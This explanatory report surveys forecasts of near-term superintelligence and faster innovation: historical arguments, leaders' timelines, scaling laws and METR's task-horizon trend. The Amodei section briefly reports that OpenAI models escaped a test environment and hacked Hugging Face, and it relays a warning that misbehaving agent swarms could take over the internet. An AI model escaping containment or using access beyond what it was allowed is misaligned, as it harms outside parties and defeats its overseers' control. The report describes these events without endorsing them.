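# Forecasts that superintelligent AI will arrive soon and speed up innovation

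## What is being predicted, and the terms used

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field. The heads of several leading AI companies expect it, or something close to it, within a few years. Some add that it could then produce decades or centuries' worth of scientific progress in a few years. Other researchers and economists expect it to arrive later, have a smaller effect, or both.

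A complete forecast that superintelligent AI will speed up innovation has four parts: a level of ability, a date, a probability and an effect on innovation. In a podcast interview on December 6, 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that science done with the help of AI might advance as far in one year as it otherwise would in 100, or even 1,000, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*. EconoTimes reported this effect but no date or probability. A month earlier, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave the other three parts, putting the chance at 35–65% that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

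A person can accept one of these claims and reject the other. They might think superintelligence is two years away but expect laboratories, clinical trials and regulators to keep science near its present pace. Or they might doubt that superintelligence is coming at all but still expect ordinary AI tools to speed up research considerably.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the argument behind the forecasts in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers often date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that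 the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good (1962) had already made the claim about innovation, writing that medicine would make "giant strides every month" and that human scientists might have to take a back seat.

Two modern terms come from this argument. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-feeding rise in ability that this might cause. Whether an explosion follows depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before, which Good's reasoning leaves out. If the next design takes twice the work and the machine doing it is three times as productive as the last one, each round takes two-thirds as long as the previous round and the process speeds up. If the machine is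 only one and a half times as productive, each round takes a third longer and the process slows down. Present-day arguments about automating AI research depend largely on which case holds.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Progress would then be so fast that changes people had thought a million years away would probably come within the next century. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising this "in thirty years" for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The essay also quotes Good's forecast, which proved wrong, that it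 was "more probable than not" that such a machine would be built within the twentieth century.

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. Later definitions often blur the two. Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce the strong kind, and asked whether a dog's mind, run for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He also allowed that the singularity might never happen. At a 1992 workshop, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another suspected they might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

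Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the word "singularity" to a wide public with the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. People still cite two of Kurzweil's dates: 2029 for a computer that can do anything a human can do, a prediction made in 1999, and 2045 for the singularity. Kurzweil explained the method in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). On a logarithmic graph, the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys has followed a straight line since 1939, rising from 0.000007 to 135 billion. Kurzweil guessed that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second and read the year off the line. The graph does not cover progress in software. Kurzweil's singularity also differs from Vinge's, because Kurzweil expects that by 2045 people will have connected their brains to computers in the cloud and will think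 with both.

### Which level of ability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can. Demis Hassabis, who chairs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition. In an October 2026 profile, Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he described AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain and said he expected it within two to three years. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), one ability still missing is learning continuously from new experience. So a model could prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove and still not meet Hassabis's definition.

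Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. It runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In ability alone, this is close to superintelligence. The definition adds the number of copies and their speed, and a good part of Amodei's case for fast progress depends on them.

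One of the AI Futures Project's milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached roughly when an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the best human team in the world with no AI. AI research is a narrow skill but a consequential one. The project's term for superintelligence is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is the subject of the 35–65% forecast.

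"Singularity" is the least settled of these terms. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports two claims that it began in 2026. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. The Collisons were describing a jump in business activity at Stripe, where the number of companies formed through its incorporation service more than doubled and new sign-ups rose 50% in a year. Clark meant the moment when AI speeds science up to a pace that humans struggle to follow. These are separate claims, so one could be true and the other false. Altman has also said that the singularity is here, but *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that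 he means a gradual change that starts while daily life still looks normal, whereas Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to Altman's remark because none of the executives had defined "singularity". He then went through several common definitions and argued that the world meets none of them. Clark has since offered a definition, but most of the others have not, and a claim that "the singularity has begun" is hard to test without one.

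### How developers make and improve models

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. Developers first run the network over an enormous body of text and other data. The network predicts what comes next at each point, and a training program adjusts the numbers slightly after every error.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person or another model, but the cheapest and most reliable is an automatic test, such as whether a program runs correctly or a proof checker accepts a proof. Tasks with such tests are checkable tasks. Developers can let a model practise them millions of times, but nobody has an equally good test for whether a research question was worth asking.

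Developers then turn the model into an AI agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser or a computer to run code on, and letting it work through many steps towards a goal. Agents can work in groups, and Altman described teams of up to 10,000 agents working on one hard problem.

All of this consumes compute, the computing power that companies use to train models, run them and test ideas for better ones. A scaling law is an equation, which researchers fit to experiments, relating a model's prediction error to the resources that went into training it. In a version that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, the error L falls with compute C as

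L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Cutting the remaining error by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Companies were confident enough to spend ever larger sums on training because the curve was regular enough for them to estimate the results in advance. The sums had to grow so fast because the curve is shallow. The other way to make progress is to find better training methods, which reach the same error with less compute, and AI might take over that work.

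A scaling law forecasts a model's prediction error. It does not forecast when a model will acquire any particular skill, including research judgement, which is the skill of deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up. Using a scaling law to predict the year superintelligence will arrive therefore requires a further assumption about how much ability corresponds to a given error.

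### How to read a forecast

A forecast of when AI will reach some level is called a timeline, and people often reduce its range of possible dates to a single year. That year can differ greatly depending on whether they choose the most likely year or the median, the date by which the total chance reaches 50%. For example, a forecaster might give superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spread the other 43% over later years and "never". The most likely year is then 2027, but the median falls in 2030. Forecasts about AI tend to have this lopsided shape because an event can come much later than expected but only a little sooner.

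The best-known case of confusing a most likely year with a median is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

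Forecasts also differ in which milestone they predict. In April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. This is at least two stages before superintelligence, so it would be wrong to report the forecast as "superintelligence by 2028". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, lists other milestones that a date may refer to, including when AI takes over AI research, when it visibly changes the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer alter the course of events. He adds that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, which makes any exact date for it partly a matter of convention.

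People also leave out a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies did impose such a slowdown, a later arrival would not show that their forecast was wrong.

The verbs in these forecasts can leave the probability or timing unclear. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and in the same sentence that it could take much longer. Someone who thought the chance was 5% could have written that, and so could someone who thought it was 60%. The sentence will still have been true if 2026 ends without powerful AI. "Will" sounds firmer, but it commits the speaker only if the rest of the sentence names something that people can check. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that Altman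 said on December 1, 2026, that by the end of 2027 what people expect AI to do "will just have totally changed". It is hard to imagine evidence that would refute this. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving". "Is arriving" fits next year and the next decade about equally well, though Wang did specify that superintelligence would vastly outperform the best humans as a contributor to progress in nearly every field.

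### What "faster innovation" could mean

A century of progress in one year is a hundredfold speed-up, but what that means depends on how progress is measured. Papers are the easiest thing to count and probably the worst guide. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers that one of its models had written. Kahn reports that they addressed a little over 370 open problems, so counting papers gives almost twice the total that counting problems does. Neither count distinguishes a famous conjecture from a minor puzzle. Mathematicians may also need months or years to understand the proofs, and it is debatable whether a result counts as progress before anyone understands it.

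Counting discoveries is better in principle, though somebody has to judge which ones matter. Medicine has a firmer measure, the number of new drugs that regulators approve, which can change quite differently from the number of promising molecules. Altman made this point in the same interview as the 1,000-year figure, saying that a drug candidate found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval. If finding a candidate takes four years and everything afterwards takes eight, cutting the four years to a few weeks makes discovery about a hundred times faster but only shortens the total time from twelve years to about eight.

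AI companies often quote another quantity, the speed of AI progress itself. Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making a company's employees 1.7 times as productive, because researchers who write code faster still have to wait for compute to run their experiments. Faster AI research also does not necessarily speed up chemistry or medicine.

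The broadest measure is productivity, the value that an economy produces for each hour of work. It reflects all the inventions that people put to use, and only those, so it is the hardest test for claims of faster innovation and usually the slowest to respond. Business activity is a poor substitute. Stripe's figures show many more companies starting up, but an analysis of US census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which Kahn also cites, found that one-person firms accounted for the rise. Their number has grown by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat. The number of new firms doesn't show whether people going into business alone with AI tools will raise productivity a great deal or hardly at all.

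## What the heads of AI companies have predicted

Over the past three years, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have made their predicted dates for very capable AI several years earlier. Dario Amodei's dates have hardly changed, and Elon Musk's have become later. These four leaders are mostly forecasting different things, so two who name the same year may not agree.

### Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI reserved the word "superintelligence" for systems dramatically more capable than AGI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the company called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Altman wrote in a September 2024 essay that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, but could take longer. Two thousand days from then would be March 2030, and three thousand would be December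 2032.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence, but he gave no year for its arrival. He gave years only for more modest steps. He wrote that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems that produce new insights would "likely" follow in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world "may" follow in 2027.

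In the same essay, Altman explains why he expects progress to speed up. Researchers already use AI to do AI research faster, which he calls a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. If AI could do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, research would go 10 or 120 times as fast. He also imagines people building the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then mining, driving trucks and running factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. He is mostly describing what would happen if such systems existed, and the only timing he gives for robots that build robots is that they "aren't that far off".

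Altman gave a date again in February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi. Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* quotes him as saying that the world may be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". That means about early 2028, at least two years sooner than "a few thousand days" implied. As evidence, he cited new results in theoretical physics and an event called First Proof, where an OpenAI model solved seven of ten research-level mathematics problems that had no published proof. He added that by the end of 2028 more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside. This second forecast could come true without superintelligence, if there were enough copies of a model no better than an average graduate, and there is no agreed way to measure intellectual capacity.

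Altman's later remarks are hard to fit into a consistent timeline. In July 2026 he told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AGI was very close and that the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 had nearly reached the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The same month he told another podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). At a conference in Abu Dhabi in November, he said that AI had been "mostly not as smart as our smartest scientists" at the start of the year and was now "mostly smarter than them". Landymore (2026) was openly sceptical of this remark in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*. Altman then said on *The a16z Show*, an investment firm's podcast, that the world was on the "eve of the singularity", according to Vice's *What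 Is 'The Singularity' and Should You Be Afraid?*.

Taken literally, Altman's statements mean that the singularity had begun in July, before AGI, and was still to come some months later. He thinks of the singularity as gradual, so the difference between being "in" it and on its "eve" matters less, but this also leaves nothing to check. The November claim is more specific. It comes close to a claim that superintelligence is here, although it covers only scientists and compares how smart they are, not how much good science they produce.

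Altman is more cautious about how quickly the world will change. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that "not much about the world changed" when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In August 2026 Altman gave the podcaster David Senra an interview partly about people's inertia in adopting AI. According to the headline of Sina's account, *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he admitted misjudging several things and said that AI isn't changing the world that fast.

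The December forecast of 100 to 1,000 years of scientific progress in one year also came with limits. EconoTimes reports that Altman named computing power as the bottleneck and thought that planned data centres could ease it. He also said that institutions might not absorb advances as quickly as machines produce them, a problem that more data centres would not solve. The forecast spans a tenfold range and gives no date, so it reads more like a description of what might be possible than an estimate.

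### OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher

OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system that can carry out whole AI research projects, including the work that people now direct. When Altman announced this goal in October 2025, along with a nearer one of building an AI research intern, he said that the company might completely fail to reach it.

OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target rather than a forecast, so it doesn't show how likely the company thinks success is. A company might sensibly choose a date it has only a one-in-three chance of meeting, because an ambitious date helps it recruit, keeps staff working on the same thing and justifies ordering chips early. The target is still some evidence that the goal is achievable by then, since OpenAI's managers see models the public hasn't seen and are unlikely to plan around something they consider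 impossible.

OpenAI also has a good deal of control over whether it meets the target. It can spend more, define "automated researcher" loosely, or hold back. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". If another such pause caused OpenAI to miss its March 2028 target, outsiders would learn very little about how hard AI research is to automate.

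### Dario Amodei

Amodei's forecasts are easier to compare with one another than Altman's because he has kept the same definition of powerful AI since October 2024, copying it into *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). His 2024 essay gave 2026 as the earliest date. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that in January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he predicted AI that could outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. Both windows run from January 2027 to January 2028. If anything, the later forecast is bolder, because powerful AI has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which is a higher standard than the one he used at Davos.

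Amodei hedged the January 2026 forecast heavily. He wrote that powerful AI "could also be considerably further out" and that AI "may simply not advance anywhere near as fast as I imagine". News accounts left out some of these qualifications. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* kept the "could", but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a "strong belief" that the world would face a country of geniuses within a year or two. Axios also quotes the essay's firmest sentence, in which Amodei wrote that if exponential progress continues, which he said is not certain, AI will outdo people at practically everything within a few years at most.

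In another passage, which Lockwood quotes in online reading notes, Amodei estimated that AI might be only one to two years away from building its next generation autonomously. OpenAI is aiming for something close to this by March 2028, slightly later than Amodei's date.

By June 2026, Amodei had strengthened his forecast from "could" to "likely". He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws "continue for only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. He uses "scaling laws" to mean that as developers add compute and training tasks, AI gets predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". This is broader than OpenAI's 2020 equation, which relates compute to prediction error. But research judgement, which powerful AI needs, is hard to measure, so it could lag behind even if the trend held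 on every available test.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents misbehaving in a similar way could be able to take over the entire internet.

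He now counts his forecast for medicine from the present rather than from the arrival of powerful AI. In 2024 he expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which means between 2031 and 2036. The early end of that range leaves very little time for powerful AI to arrive first, unless weaker systems can do much of the work.

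### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis's forecast has moved the furthest in the shortest time. Tom's Guide reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could still be five to ten years away, in May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he said two to three years. The middle of his range moved more than four years closer in ten months, from mid-2033 to spring 2029. Accounts of his forecasts in between differ. МирТесен's *Демис Хассабис*, a post on a Russian media platform, reports that he said five to eight years in February, while the October profile in *The Wall Street Journal* gives three to five years as his earlier 2026 figure. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, so his dates may be a better guide to his beliefs than his tone.

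According to Free Press Journal, Hassabis would test for AGI by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein arrived at in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports a version with a cut-off of 1901, in which the system has to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Both versions require the system to come up with the theory on its own. AI's best-known results in mathematics demonstrate a different skill, proving conjectures that other people have stated.

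Exame reports that Hassabis no longer runs DeepMind day to day, following a change of role announced in August. He is now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and chair of DeepMind, and he still runs the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. He wants to apply AGI to physics first, with human scientists working alongside it. He says curing cancer involves "hard things, but not impossible things".

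### Elon Musk

In April 2024, Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. He also predicted that the total computing power of AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years, or by 2029. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes both forecasts. In July 2026, Musk told *The Economist* that AI would overtake humanity as a whole, again in about five years, which moves the date to about 2031.

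News accounts differ on what Musk predicted in July. Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026), from Hungary, reports a prediction that AI will exceed the total intelligence of humanity, including its knowledge and culture. The headline of Ingham's *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (2026) leaves out the word "total". In Russia, Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* reports a forecast that AI will handle any task better than a person can. These are three different milestones. A billion copies of a fairly ordinary model might exceed humanity's total intelligence and still be worse than a skilled person at some tasks, such as plumbing.

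On August 31 Musk wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, excluding tasks that require "shaping atoms". This is the most testable of his open forecasts, and an AI that fulfilled it would be close to superintelligent at intellectual work. Marcus doubts the forecast, pointing out that machines still make things up and struggle with many tasks that smart people can usually do. He twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet but got no reply.

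In November Musk said that superintelligence had arrived, just after an Anthropic mathematician and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He called the proof "yet another mind-blowing thing achieved by super intelligence" (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026), and the next day he welcomed people to the singularity. He did not say which model had reached superintelligence (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

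Musk may have been using "superintelligence" more loosely. Kommersant reports that in late September President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to use that word instead of "artificial intelligence", and that Musk backed the change in October. If the word now covers any AI, its arrival in November is compatible with Musk's expectation that AI will need another year to become superhuman at everything digital.

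### Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, wrote in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published in August 2026, that "in the next few years" people will be able to use superintelligence "beyond human capacity". He expects individuals to use it to make discoveries, start businesses and improve their health. In his view, it will contribute more through invention than through automation. CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* highlights his argument that as many people and businesses as possible should have it. His forecast is too vague about timing to test before about 2030.

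Wang, who runs AI at Meta, has gone further. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that what keeps models from greatly surpassing humanity in every field is "no longer intelligence". He says they lack specialist know-how, experimentation and "plumbing", by which he seems to mean the technical work of connecting models to everything they need. According to ETV Bharat, he argues that AI will soon be able to automate AI research because this research demands much less intellect than proving the Riemann hypothesis. His argument assumes that the two jobs differ mainly in how much intellect they take, and leaves out research judgement.

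### Where the leaders disagree

The table turns the main open forecasts into calendar dates. The words in quotation marks show how firmly each leader put it.

| Leader | Said in | What is to arrive | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | February 2026 | Early versions of superintelligence | About early 2028 ("may") | Hindustan Times |
| Altman | February 2026 | More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | End of 2028 ("could") | Hindustan Times |
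| Altman | December 2026 | 100 to 1,000 years of scientific progress in one year | No date ("could") | EconoTimes |
| Amodei | June 2026 | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling laws hold ("likely") | Amodei |
| Amodei | September 2026 | Cures for most major diseases | 2031 to 2036 ("could") | Amodei |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognition | Late 2028 to late 2029 ("could") | Tom's Guide |
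| Musk | July 2026 | More intelligence than all of humanity | About mid-2031 | Népszava |
| Musk | August 2026 | Superhuman ability at anything digital | End of 2027 ("will") | Marcus |
| Zuckerberg | August 2026 | Superintelligence that people can use | "The next few years" ("will") | Zuckerberg |

Most of the dates for AI at or above human level fall between mid-2027 and late 2029. Hassabis's date for AGI is the latest of these, even though AGI only has to match people, while Amodei's "powerful AI" has to beat Nobel Prize winners. This is probably because Hassabis requires AGI to have the full range of human abilities. A system that outdid every living biologist but could not keep learning from its own experience could meet Amodei's definition, but Hassabis would not call it AGI. Both forecasts could therefore come true, with powerful AI arriving a year or two before AGI.

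They also disagree about whether present methods are enough. Amodei expects powerful AI to be similar in form to today's language models, though he allows for a different design. Altman wrote in 2025 that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us" and that the insights behind OpenAI's existing models would take the field very far. At the New Delhi summit, Hassabis and LeCun questioned whether current architectures could reach AGI. Asked about those doubts, Altman said that OpenAI was converting some of the biggest sceptics, "maybe not some of the ones from today". Two months later Hassabis listed what was missing, including continuous learning, reliable memory over long tasks, and reasoning free of elementary mistakes. By October he had nevertheless cut his forecast to two to three years. These positions are compatible if researchers can be expected to find the missing ideas soon, especially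 with AI's help.

Several of the leaders now want to slow the progress they are forecasting. Amodei argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. At the end of November Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, which society could raise as safety measures improve. Hassabis is warier of new rules and has said "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

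OpenAI has suggested how to set such limits. It would combine other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. If L is the prediction error in the scaling law, measured in the usual units, then

perplexity = e^L

Perplexity therefore falls as predictably as the error does when compute increases. It is no better than the error for predicting particular skills, which is presumably why OpenAI would not rely on it alone.

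According to Wang, Zuckerberg has asked every AI company, including Meta, to devote the vast majority of its compute to serving people and customers instead of to recursive self-improvement. That would leave far less compute for recursive self-improvement, which Amodei considers the main cause of the acceleration since the summer.

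## The case that automating AI research will bring superintelligence within years

Most forecasts that superintelligence will arrive before 2030 assume that AI will soon take over AI research. The argument has four steps:

1. Models have become steadily more capable as developers have added compute and found better training methods.
2. Agents built on those models now do much of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
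3. Once agents do nearly all of it, the amount of research a company can do no longer depends on how many people it employs. It depends on how many AI researchers it can run and how good they are.
4. Better AI then does more and better research, which produces better AI again, until it reaches superintelligence.

The word "nearly" in the third step is important. If AI does a share p of the work instantly and people do the rest as slowly as before, the whole job goes 1/(1−p) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. This relationship, known as Amdahl's law, is why people who accept the argument expect most of the acceleration to come late and suddenly. It also means that a small remainder of human work could limit the overall speed. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, by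 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the company's model Claude already writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

People at Anthropic are still better than Claude at research judgement, and a natural objection is that judgement is the most important part of the job. Favaro and Clark reply that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude already does well. Even if AI never learned to choose good problems, people could direct far more work than they do now by spending most of their time choosing them. Favaro and Clark also suggest that models may learn judgement as they learned to explain why a joke is funny, after failing at it for a time. That is a guess, and they admit it is unclear whether today's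 training methods can produce good judgement.

### The length of task that AI can do

The best-known evidence that AI is improving steadily comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

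METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. One task is to speed up a Python program by running it on graphics chips, which takes a specialist about eight hours, according to the blog emptysqua.re. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.

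Next, an AI agent attempts every task six times and software checks the results. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If k were 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

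The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes people, not by how long an agent works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR times start out knowing little about the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An experienced employee would often need much less time, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of that employee's work.

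From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and the trend has since looked faster. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024. Part of the speedup comes from the change of tasks, because the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for models released since 2023. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 scored lower than before and GPT-5 scored higher, which makes the trend line steeper.

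Favaro and Clark put Claude Opus 3's horizon at about four minutes in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6's at 12 hours two years later. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had found to have a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR could not be more exact because its test had too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

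METR has since added harder tasks in its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

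Outsiders have checked METR's statistics, and the growth rate looks more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. If METR's human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every four months, that would shift a forecast by only about five months. It would be worse if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, because that could change the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

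Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed that easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which probably made progress look faster than it was. But this can't explain the later rise in METR's estimates, from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 about a year later. That rise is roughly three and a half doublings, in a range where Fithian found that difficulty increases regularly with task length.

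### Extending the trend

Suppose the horizon stood at 16 hours in May 2026 and keeps doubling every d months. It will then reach H hours after

d × log₂(H/16)

months. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000, so these lengths are 3.4 and 7 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | March 2027 | January 2028 |
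| 4 months (trend since 2023) | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | April 2028 | June 2030 |

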